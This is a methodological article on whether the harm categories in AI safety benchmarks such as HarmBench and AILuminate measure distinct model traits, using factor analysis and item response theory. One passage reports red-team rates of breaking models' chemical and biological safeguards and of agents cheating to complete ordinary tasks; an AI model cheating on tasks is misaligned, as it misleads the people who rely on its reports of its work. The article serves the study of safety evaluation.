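# Whether the Categories in AI Harm Taxonomies Measure Separable Constructs

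## What harm categories are supposed to measure

An AI safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with rules for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run it on language models, the systems behind chatbots, to measure how often they give harmful help or behave badly. Most benchmarks sort their prompts into harm categories such as fraud, hate, privacy and self-harm, and the full list is called a harm taxonomy. Red teams, people who attack a model on purpose to find its faults, usually group their findings under a similar list. Readers then see one score per category for each model.

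The category names suggest that each score measures something different about the model. That may be true, or the fraud, hate and privacy scores may all measure the same few general habits, such as a readiness to decline anything that sounds dangerous.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update of ChatGPT, is a typical example. OpenAI ran its models on difficult conversations modelled on real use and counted the share of responses that did not break the company's content policy. These are the scores for the outgoing model and for one of its replacements:

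| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.939 | 0.922 |

OpenAI found statistically significant differences between the two models only on gore and sexual content, and it added a safeguard outside the model for sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, still reports one score per category.

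A reader of such a table will probably conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol handles gore poorly, that this weakness is separate from how it handles hate speech, and that OpenAI could fix one without changing the other. Benchmark developers encourage this inference. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, writes in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that its grades for individual hazards support "targeted system improvement initiatives" and offer insight into each system's strengths and weaknesses.

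The figure of 0.765 means only that the model answered about three quarters of one set of gore conversations acceptably. OpenAI built its sets around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the gore set may be harder than the hate set. A reader has to assume something about what underlies the category to infer a weakness from the score, and a repair from the weakness.

### Where the categories come from

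Most taxonomies start from lists of things that companies and governments already forbid. To build *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark of 510 harmful requests, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, had GPT-4 condense them into one summary, and wrote the requests by hand with that summary as a guide. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) traces the categories common in other benchmarks, such as illegal activity, fraud, privacy and hate speech, to overlapping provider policies as well. Companies write these policies to tell customers what they may not do, and have no reason to make each rule correspond to a separate trait of a model.

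The lists also mix several ways of dividing up harms. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a collection of five benchmarks from Stanford University, covers six risk categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Violence is a subject, while deception is a behavior that can occur on any subject. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, also mixes subjects and behaviors, listing chemical and biological risks beside "loss of control", an area that includes agents cheating to complete ordinary tasks. *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an enterprise taxonomy that the testing company Artificial Analysis drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft. It has a "content" area for topics such as self-harm and child safety, and a "human–AI interaction" area for model behaviors such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to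 hear.

Some categories depend on who is harmed or how. OpenAI divides by victim when it separates sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, and by who is asking when it runs further tests for users under 18. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the entry on AILuminate groups the hazards by kind of harm: physical, non-physical, and "contextual" (such as unsafe specialised advice). A request for a letter that tricks a pensioner out of her savings is fraud by subject, deception by conduct, and a crime in law, and a taxonomy organised by victim would class it as a harm to the elderly. Records of real incidents often carry several harm labels for the same reason.

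HarmBench makes the mixture easy to study because Mazeika and colleagues sorted the same requests in two ways. Seven semantic categories describe a request's content: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Four functional categories describe its form. There are 200 standard requests, which stand alone; 100 contextual ones, which include background text; 110 multimodal ones, which include an image; and 100 that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues explain why they wanted contextual requests by comparing two about cocaine. One asks for synthesis instructions, which a search engine would supply. The other gives the model several chemistry papers and asks which route would be easiest to carry out at home without getting caught. Answering the second request requires the ability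 to read and compare the papers as well as a willingness to help.

Most semantic categories contain both standard and contextual requests, so a cybercrime score combines the two forms. Copyright is an exception because the same 100 items make up the category under both schemes. The original benchmark also checks those items with a separate scorer, a program that looks for matching text. If a model does badly on copyright, the cause could be the subject, the form of the request or the scorer, and the category score alone isn't enough to identify which.

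### Constructs, latent variables and factors

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a construct is the attribute that a test's designers want to measure, such as anxiety in a person or readiness to help with fraud in a language model. Constructs can't be observed directly, so statistical models represent them with latent variables. A factor is a latent variable that researchers estimate from how scores vary together. If language models that do well on fraud tests also tend to do well on hate tests, factor analysis represents what the two scores share as a single number for each model.

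In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) distinguish a construct, which is a theoretical attribute, from a latent dimension, which is an axis estimated from data. They adopt a strict criterion from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom: a test is valid for a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. They regard a model's tendency to decline harmful requests as a strong candidate because an identifiable training process instils it, so something in the model could cause the differences in results. Even so, their audit of HarmBench, which a later section discusses, finds that a single dimension does not account for the answers. They treat category labels more modestly, as hypotheses about what the items have in common.

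### Three senses of "separable"

To say that two harm categories are separable can mean three different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

Categories are separable in content when their prompts are about different things. Anyone can check this by reading the prompts, and for chemical and biological weapons it is plainly true.

Two harm categories are separable in scores when models that do well on one do not reliably do well on the other. Categories can differ in content and still rank models in the same order, as Gray Swan's results show. Its testers broke the chemical safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon in 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7% of single attempts, and the biological safeguards in 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The order is also the same for cheating on tasks, which has nothing to do with weapons, at 0.8%, 1.1% and 8.0%. Similarly, among the six model versions in OpenAI's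 table, the version with the lowest score on sexual content (0.836) also has the lowest on sexual content involving minors (0.829), and the version with the highest score on one (0.989) has the highest on the other (0.991). Three models, or six close relatives from one company, are far too few for a conclusion, but a proper test would look for this pattern.

Two harm categories are separable under change when a developer can alter a model's behaviour in one without altering it in the other. Scores from finished models give only indirect evidence of this. If every developer trains against fraud and hate together, and some train harder than others, the two scores will rise and fall together across models even if separate training would have worked. Conversely, companies with different policies may produce models whose fraud and hate scores diverge, even though training any one of those models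 to refuse more fraud requests would also make it refuse more requests about hate.

### What clusters of prompts can show

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on content. The researchers pooled the prompts from five benchmarks: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and a privacy-oriented set from the company GretelAI. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. They then compressed the embeddings to two dimensions and used an algorithm to group the points into clusters.

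Bennion and colleagues judged the clustering by its silhouette score. For a single prompt, let *a* be its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. It is near 1 for a prompt deep inside its own cluster, 0 for one on a border, and negative for one closer to another cluster. The best practical configuration reached an average of 0.470. A prompt with that score is a little over half as far from its own cluster as from the next one, so the groups are visible but overlap a good deal. When the researchers varied the number of clusters, the silhouette peaked at 0.455 with six clusters, while a second criterion favoured five. They chose six. Hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning were among the themes that stood out most.

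The figure may overstate how separate the clusters are, because Bennion and colleagues picked their settings to make the silhouette high, and they acknowledge that the compression method can distort distances. The cluster names are not independent evidence for the usual categories either, because GPT-4 chose them from the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy after seeing four prompts from each cluster. Half of the prompts in each of GretelAI and WildGuardMix are longer than 700 characters, while the median lengths in the other three datasets are between 55 and 136. GretelAI concentrates on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm, so the style of these two datasets may also explain part of what separates those topics from the rest.

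Even perfect clusters would describe only the prompts, because no model answered them in the study. Suppose a model forms one overall estimate of how dangerous a request is and refuses everything above a fixed threshold. Its fraud and self-harm prompts could be at opposite ends of the map, but both scores would depend on the same threshold, and raising it would make both worse. Prompts that are close together can also get different responses. The two cocaine requests from HarmBench are close in meaning, but a model might refuse the plain one every time and comply with the one that has papers attached. Distance between prompts describes their language, so learning how models behave requires collecting their answers.

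### Properties and sums

Even with the answers, a researcher should expect different findings depending on the kind of category. Psychometricians distinguish two kinds.

A reflective construct is a property that causes the item scores. A model's score on item *j* can be written as xⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ, where η is the model's position on the property, λⱼ is how strongly the item responds to it, and εⱼ is the part of the score specific to that item. If the εⱼ terms are independent of one another and of η, the covariance of any two items *j* and *k* is λⱼλₖ times the variance of η. Items that respond to the property in the same direction must therefore correlate, unless the models hardly differ in η. This makes a reflective reading testable, because fraud items that do not correlate in a varied pool of models are not indicators of one fraud property. It also makes single items replaceable, since dropping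 one makes the score less precise but does not change what it measures.

A formative construct is defined by its items. Its score is their weighted sum, I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and someone has to choose the weights. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and occupation. A person who loses a job drops in status but is no less educated. The items need not correlate, and removing one changes what the score means.

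The Artificial Analysis Safety Index fits the formative description. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first part and zero on the second. The two parts may well be negatively correlated across models, which would not be a flaw because the index is meant to measure the balance between them.

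A single category can also be a sum of this kind. The data protection area in the Artificial Analysis taxonomy includes disclosure of personal information, disclosure of training data and theft of the model itself. There is no obvious reason why a model that discloses home addresses should also be easy to steal. A company with legal duties over its data may still want one figure for the whole area, and a regulator may want to set a minimum for it. Stewart and colleagues grant that a score built from behaviours that do not rise and fall together can rank models on overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. They object to reading more into the score, because two models with equal totals can differ sharply on any one behaviour.

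A sum needs defensible weights, which safety benchmarks often lack. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on proportions of passes and fails. A plain pass rate counts every prompt equally, so the weight of each behaviour depends on how many prompts the designers happened to write about it. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

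Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often such requests occur in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, they use refusal rates of 0.978 on self-harm and 0.848 on sexual content, and prevalences of 0.05% and 5.93%. Their formula gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs. The refusal rates look broadly alike, but the resulting exposures differ by a factor of about 800. A policymaker could reasonably act on those numbers without believing that "sexual content" names a single property of the model.

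The kind of separability a category needs depends on how its score will be used. OpenAI put a safeguard outside GPT-5.6 Sol to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. For the safeguard to recognise that material, the category had to be separable in content. Retraining the model to do better on sexual content and nothing else would require a category that is separable under change.

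## Collecting scores that can show a difference between categories

To check whether two harm categories, such as fraud and hate, are separable in scores, a researcher gives many models the same prompts and records the results in a response matrix. Each row is a model, each column is an item (one prompt with its scoring rule), and each cell is the model's score on that item. A model's fraud score is its average over the fraud items, and the researcher can then correlate fraud scores with hate scores across models. Mistakes in collecting the data can hide a real difference between categories or create a false one.

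### Filling in the matrix

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, built one of the largest matrices of safety scores. They sent 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to as many as 192 chat models and collected one response to each. They scored the responses with each benchmark's own scorer, which gives a one to responses the benchmark rewards and a zero to the rest. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a one means the model refused, but on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, it means the model answered. A researcher who overlooks this difference will misread the sign of a correlation between the two kinds of benchmark.

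Only 169 of the models had complete responses on all eight benchmarks, and scorer failures left 134 with a score for every item. Losing models this way can bias the results if the missing models are unusual, for instance because they write answers that a scorer can't parse.

A score in the matrix can also measure the wrong thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, the larger Stanford project to which HELM Safety belongs. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks that require an exact answer in free text, and 0.74 on ten others. They attributed the low correlation to formatting, because HELM shows models worked examples first and their own tests did not, and they dropped the four benchmarks. The check is rough because only three models appear in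 both datasets. Still, a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format scores zero, and a matrix full of such zeros measures whether models follow the required format.

### Prompts that nearly every model passes

If every model refuses a prompt, its column has no variance, so its correlation with any other column can't be calculated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed these columns and unanswered items, which left 5,067 items.

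Prompts that almost every model passes cause more trouble, because they usually stay in the data. Suppose half the models pass one prompt and 95% pass another, and a single property determines both results, so that every model that passes the harder prompt also passes the easier one. The covariance is 0.50 − (0.50 × 0.95) = 0.025, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.22, and the correlation is only 0.23. A researcher could easily conclude that the prompts measure different things when they differ only in difficulty.

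*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses tetrachoric correlations, which reduce this problem. The method assumes that a continuous variable underlies each pass-or-fail result and estimates how strongly two such variables correlate. But for any two prompts, it needs models in all four combinations of passing and failing. In a pool of 16 models, a prompt with a 95% pass rate will have about one failure, which is too few to fill all four.

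Whole benchmarks can saturate as well, as some of the datasets in HELM Safety have. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks where the gap between the best model and the median model was below 0.05 on a normalised scale. Categories within one benchmark can also differ in how close they are to the ceiling. MultiJail has 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, under 18 harm categories. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that models responded safely to 86.5% of its prompts about child abuse and 97.8% of those soliciting personal information. If the personal-information score correlates weakly with the others, the reason could simply be that models rarely fail on those prompts.

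### Turning grades into passes and fails

Many scorers grade each response, then convert the grade to pass or fail. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each response from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and 5 as safe. A response that refuses but reveals some usable details gets a 3, so it counts as unsafe, just like a full set of instructions. If models differ mainly in how much they reveal, pass/fail scores hide most of the difference.

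Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pass mark affected their results by fitting another statistical model to the full grades. Its safety estimates correlated at 0.952 with those from the pass/fail model, because most responses received a 1 or a 5. This suggests that the pass mark has little effect on the overall ranking, though it could still affect the results for a category with many middling grades.

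A pass mark also adds noise when many responses lie close to it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected some responses again to see how often a model's scores changed. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests that a trained classifier scores, the median model's score changed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where the scorer compares answers with reference answers and is sensitive to the pass mark, it changed on 25%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the pass mark may not account for the whole gap. Researchers who keep the original grades can at least repeat the analysis with a different pass mark.

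### Pools that are too wide or too narrow

Correlations between categories depend on which models are in the pool. Adding a few deliberately unsafe models, such as ones with their safety training removed, raises the correlation between any two categories on which those models do badly.

Let *p* be the unsafe models' share of the pool, and let them score *D* standard deviations below the others on both categories. If the correlation within each group is *r*, the correlation across the whole pool is

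(*r* + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*²) / (1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*²).

In a pool of 45 ordinary models and five unsafe ones, with *D* = 4 and no correlation within either group, *p*(1 − *p*)*D*² is 0.09 × 16 = 1.44, and the overall correlation is 1.44/2.44, or 0.59. This figure describes the pool accurately, since removing safety training did lower both scores, but it is not evidence of whether ordinary models that handle fraud well also handle hate well.

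Model size has a similar effect on tests of ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that appeared to reflect model size. Release date may have the same effect on safety scores if developers improve their training in every category over time. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, regresses scores on release date and analyses the residuals. This adjustment can also remove a real common improvement, so it is best to report the correlations with and without it.

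A single row can also be a problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' pool includes Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to classify text as safe or unsafe. It may well be an outlier on several benchmarks among models built for conversation.

A very narrow pool has the opposite fault, because the systems differ so little that noise can easily hide a correlation. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the share of variance in judge models' scores that came from differences between the systems under test. When the pool was limited to ten current frontier models, that share fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of four sets of prompts. Those prompts test general answer quality, but a safety matrix limited to the best-defended models is likely to have the same problem.

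### Noise from single responses

A chat model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect on a response matrix. They generated passes and fails from a single known factor and applied principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance. With perfect measurement, that component would capture nearly all the variance. It captured only 24% with one response per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

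Averaging explains most of the improvement. If 24% of the variance in single responses is real and 76% is noise, averaging ten responses divides the noise variance by ten. The real share becomes 24/(24 + 7.6), or 76%, close to the simulated result. The simulation contained no other dimensions of safety, but a researcher who saw only the 24% figure might think they accounted for the remaining three quarters of the variance.

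The simulation treats each prompt as its own column. Category scores are less noisy because they average over many prompts. For a fixed number of responses, it is usually better to add new prompts to a category than to repeat existing ones. A hundred fraud prompts with one response each give a more precise fraud score than ten prompts with ten responses each, because the larger set also averages out the peculiarities of individual prompts. Some repeats are still needed to measure the noise.

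Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, does not guarantee identical responses. Caching can hide this variation. When Anand asked judge models to score the same answers again, the service relaying the requests initially returned stored copies of the earlier replies in 99.8% of cases, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent to anyone who didn't notice.

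### Related models are not separate cases

Standard formulas for the precision of a correlation assume that the rows of data are independent. When each row is a language model, this assumption often fails, because different groups fine-tune, merge or compress the same base model. Hardy and colleagues found many such related models among the more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They warn that treating related models as independent overstates precision and biases the estimated structure towards the largest model families.

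Relations between models can be hard to see. Models from one developer may have had the same safety training even if their base models differ. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can link models from different companies. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a Llama model from Meta that was trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. They also found two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model under different names. The two entries' answers differed on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, less than either entry's own answers differed between repeated runs.

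The MultiJail study shows how far the number of rows can exceed the number of models. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations, but these were 16 base models at up to four settings for the randomness of their output. In their safety estimates, 99.7% of the variance lay between base models and only 0.3% between settings of the same model. A standard formula for the effective number of cases is

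*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of rows, *m* the average number of rows per group and ρ the share of variance between groups. Here that is 61/(1 + 2.81 × 0.997), or 16. Even 16 may be generous, because six of the base models come from Google and four from xAI.

If the correlation between two categories is 0.60, a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.74 with 61 independent models, but from 0.15 to 0.84 with 16. The wider interval is compatible with almost unrelated categories and with nearly identical ones. The extra settings work like repeated measurements, making each model's score more precise without adding new models. Zhang and colleagues refit their model to the 16 base models alone, and the safety ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.993). They report that check for rankings and language differences, but their finding that one factor dominates comes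 from the larger matrix.

How similar two related models appear also depends on which score is compared. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied companies that test many variants in private and publish the best. For five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model, the typical correlation between versions was about 0.90 over all items from two benchmarks, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The 0.46 rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects instead of single questions in the larger benchmark. Researchers who want to count effectively independent cases should therefore measure the dependence between models using the category scores they plan to analyse.

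### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise weakens correlations. Let each observed score be a true value plus an error, with errors that are unrelated to the true values and to each other. The errors then add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance between them, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not noise. The correction for attenuation divides the correlation between two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose fraud and hate scores correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80. The estimated correlation between the underlying properties is 0.60/√0.56, or 0.80. The two properties would then share 64% of their variance, compared with 36% for the raw scores.

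Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting a category's prompts into two halves and correlating the half-scores across models. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full set is about 2*h*/(1 + *h*), so halves that correlate at 0.54 imply a reliability of 0.70. The estimate applies only to the pool of models tested, because reliability falls when the models are more alike.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their evidence of shared structure conservative because noise weakens the correlations in their analysis. The same noise makes categories look more separate than they are, so a low correlation between two unreliable scores is weak evidence that the categories measure different things.

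The correction can also overstate the correlation. If one judge model scores both categories and is lenient towards the same models in each, the errors are correlated and the observed correlation is already too high. Dividing it by a number below one raises it further. When the reliability estimates are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

Running one judge repeatedly does not measure all of the error, because the judge may favour the same model every time. Anand shows that with one judge, reliability can never exceed σ²ₛ/(σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ), however many prompts a benchmark has, where σ²ₛ is the variance between systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from judges favouring different systems. For judges grading one answer at a time on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, this limit was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with six current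 judges.

### Does factor analysis suit language models?

Some researchers doubt that these methods apply to language models at all. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had written for people. They left out factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well a test's items agree, because both need a suitable sample of individuals and they considered it unclear how to draw one from language models. A psychologist can define a population, such as adults in the United States, and sample from it, but researchers studying language models are limited to the released models they can afford to test. It is also debatable whether one model counts as an individual or, since it can play many characters, as a population.

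Jung and colleagues also cite two studies in which language models filled in personality questionnaires and their answers produced arbitrary factors. This evidence is less directly relevant to safety benchmarks, which mostly record how a model handles a request rather than how it rates statements about itself, but the sampling problem applies to both kinds of test.

Safety matrices have far more prompts than models, so a prompt that happens to divide a small pool of models perfectly can seem infinitely good at telling safer models from less safe ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regularised their estimates by adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones. They then split the models into random halves, picked the 25 prompts that separated models most sharply in one half, and checked how much of that sharpness remained in the other. Regularisation raised the share that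 remained from 28% to 68% for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 38% to 76% for HarmBench. Random halves can put closely related models on both sides, so a split by model family would be a harder test.

Desai and colleagues dealt with related models by grouping their 53 models into 31 families and resampling whole families. They drew families at random with replacement, kept all the members of each, recalculated the correlation, and repeated this many times to get a confidence interval. Resampling by family can't account for links between families, such as distillation. They also analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, and their main results held in both groups.

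These methods make the estimates more stable and represent their uncertainty more accurately, but they don't turn a collection of available models into a random sample. A result may therefore not extend to other models. A researcher can use a correlation among 134 models to examine whether two categories rank those models differently, but would need new data to find out whether next year's models show the same pattern.

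### Minimum conditions for a usable dataset

Existing datasets tend to be strong on either repeats or models. Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses per prompt but from only 16 base models and five developers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered 192 models from 36 developers but collected one response per prompt for their main analysis. A dataset for testing whether categories are separable in scores should have at least the following:

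- **Enough unrelated models.** For a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 to exclude 0.80, the pool needs about 27 independent models, and more if the scores need correcting for noise. The dataset should list each model's base model, developer, release date and any known distillation.
- **Prompts on which models differ.** Each category needs a good number of prompts that some models pass and others fail. Zhang and colleagues used safe-response rates between 5% and 95% when choosing their reference prompts, which is a reasonable starting range.
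- **Original responses and grades.** Other researchers can then change the pass mark or the judge, and can see why any cells are empty.
- **Repeated responses.** About ten per prompt are advisable if prompts are the columns of the analysis. For category scores, repeats on a subset may be enough to measure the noise.
- **A reliability estimate for every category,** calculated on the same pool as the correlations.
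- **Results with and without deliberately unsafe models,** so that a handful of rows cannot produce the correlation unnoticed.

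## Testing whether a category's items form one scale

A correlation between fraud scores and hate scores is easy to interpret only if each score measures one thing. If the fraud items mix two unrelated behaviours, their average describes neither. Researchers can check for this within a single category or benchmark using item response theory (IRT), a family of methods from educational testing. IRT predicts each pass or fail in the response matrix from the model's position on an unobserved scale and the item's properties. If one scale predicts the results about as well as several do, that is a good reason to give the items a single score.

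### Difficulty and discrimination

In the two-parameter version of IRT, the probability that model *m* passes item *j* is

P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θₘ is the model's position on the scale. The item's difficulty, bⱼ, is the position at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, aⱼ, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a model at +1 passes 73% of the time and a model at −1 passes 27%. If the discrimination is 3, those rates become 95% and 5%.

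The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set the average of the model pool to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An item's difficulty therefore depends on the pool, so the same prompt looks harder among weaker models. For this reason, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* against treating these parameters as intrinsic properties of the items.

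IRT also handles items that correlate weakly only because one is much easier than the other. It can put prompts with pass rates of 50% and 95% on one scale by assigning them difficulties such as 0 and −2.9. A researcher has reason to add a second scale only if the results still show a pattern after IRT accounts for difficulty and discrimination.

The one-parameter version, or Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing, which accounts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding this minimum improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, HarmBench, and suggest that lenient judging of some items has the same effect as guessing.

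The four-parameter version adds a ceiling on the probability of passing an item, so even the best models may fail it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 114 models. If strong models fail an item that weak models pass, the two-parameter version has to distort the item's difficulty or discrimination, while the four-parameter version can give it a low ceiling. Of the 200 items their method ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys. A judge that misreads careful answers could produce the same pattern on a safety benchmark, so researchers should check the scoring of an item that fits badly before they assign it to a second scale.

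### Equal totals with opposite profiles

The multidimensional version gives each model a position on several scales and each item a discrimination on each of them:

P = σ(Σₖ aⱼₖ(θₘₖ − bⱼₖ)).

An item can depend on more than one scale, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. HarmBench's request to compare chemistry papers on cocaine may be similar, because a model can avoid giving harmful help either by refusing or by being unable to follow the papers.

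Suppose a benchmark has ten items that depend only on a refusal scale and ten that depend only on a copyright scale, all with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0. Model A is at +1 on refusal and −1 on copyright, so on average it would pass 7.3 refusal items and 2.7 copyright items. Model B is at −1 on refusal and +1 on copyright, so it would average 2.7 and 7.3. Both models have an expected total of 10 out of 20, but B is far more likely than A to comply with a dangerous request.

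A single scale on which every item has discrimination 1 puts both models at 0 and predicts a 50% chance of passing for every item. Log-loss, a standard measure of prediction error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the fit gave to the actual result, averaged over all responses. Lower values are better. A constant prediction of 50% has a log-loss of 0.693, while the correct two-scale description has an expected log-loss of 0.582 for these models.

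The pool of models has to be varied enough to reveal the second scale. If it contained only models like A and B, a single scale running from B to A could explain the results, with negative discriminations for the copyright items. Including a model that does well on both kinds of item and one that does badly on both would rule out that single scale.

Real models can also have nearly equal totals but different profiles. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Their totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

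### One, three and seven dimensions in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied these methods to HELM Safety's published item-level scores to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results. Four of HELM Safety's five datasets could plausibly measure such a tendency, but three (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest) were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94.

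A saturated dataset can still rank models. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a scale to AnthropicRedTeam even though 67 of their 77 models scored above 0.95. A score of 0.957 on its 1,000 prompts means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one, so models with those scores clearly differ. But with so few failures, it is much harder to tell whether the models fail for different reasons.

That left HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 0.67. Stewart and colleagues had complete data for 81 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. HELM uses HarmBench's 400 text items, two of which dropped out when the researchers converted the grades to passes and fails. The remaining 398 were 199 standard requests, 99 contextual ones and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

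The researchers started with the correlations between items. If the items reflected only one factor plus noise, only one component of the correlation matrix should be larger than the components of random data with the same pass rates, but several were. This check is rough because correlations between pass-or-fail items also depend on the items' difficulty, and the researchers treat it as a screening step.

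For the main test, they hid a random 20% of the responses, fitted each version of IRT to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits. Some fits were exploratory, which means that any item could depend on any factor. Others were confirmatory, with each item assigned in advance to one factor. One confirmatory fit grouped items by type of request (standard, contextual or copyright), and the other used HarmBench's seven content categories. The main results were as follows:

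| Fit | Estimated values | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| One scale, one-parameter | 479 | 0.330 |
| One scale, two-parameter | 877 | 0.470 |
| One scale, three-parameter | 1,275 | 0.322 |
| Two exploratory factors | 1,754 | 0.287 |
| Three factors by type of request | 1,039 | 0.258 |
| Seven factors by harm content | 1,363 | 0.255 |

Even one scale captures a lot, since predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.634. The best single scale gives the actual result a typical probability of 72%, and the three request types raise this to 77%. The three-factor fit beat the best single scale in all five splits. Exploratory fits with three to ten factors all had log-losses between 0.282 and 0.285, so they give no clear reason to choose a particular number of factors.

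The five splits use the same 81 models, so the small variation between them (a standard deviation of 0.006 for the three-factor fit) does not show how the results would change with other models. Some of these models are closely related, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. When a response from one version is hidden, the other version's responses remain in the data. Hiding whole model families would be a harder test.

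In the three-factor fit, the standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, so they share about 62% of their variance. The copyright factor correlates at 0.451 with the standard factor and 0.603 with the contextual one. Stewart and colleagues think copyright forms a separate factor because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that hasn't memorised a song's lyrics can't recite them, even if it readily complies with harmful requests.

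To test whether copyright was the only exception, the researchers removed the copyright items and compared a single scale for the other 298 items with separate factors for standard and contextual requests. The log-loss was 0.293 with one scale and 0.278 with two factors. The second factor improved predictions in all five splits, but it raised the typical probability assigned to the actual result by only about one percentage point. A single score therefore loses little when ranking models on requests other than copyright.

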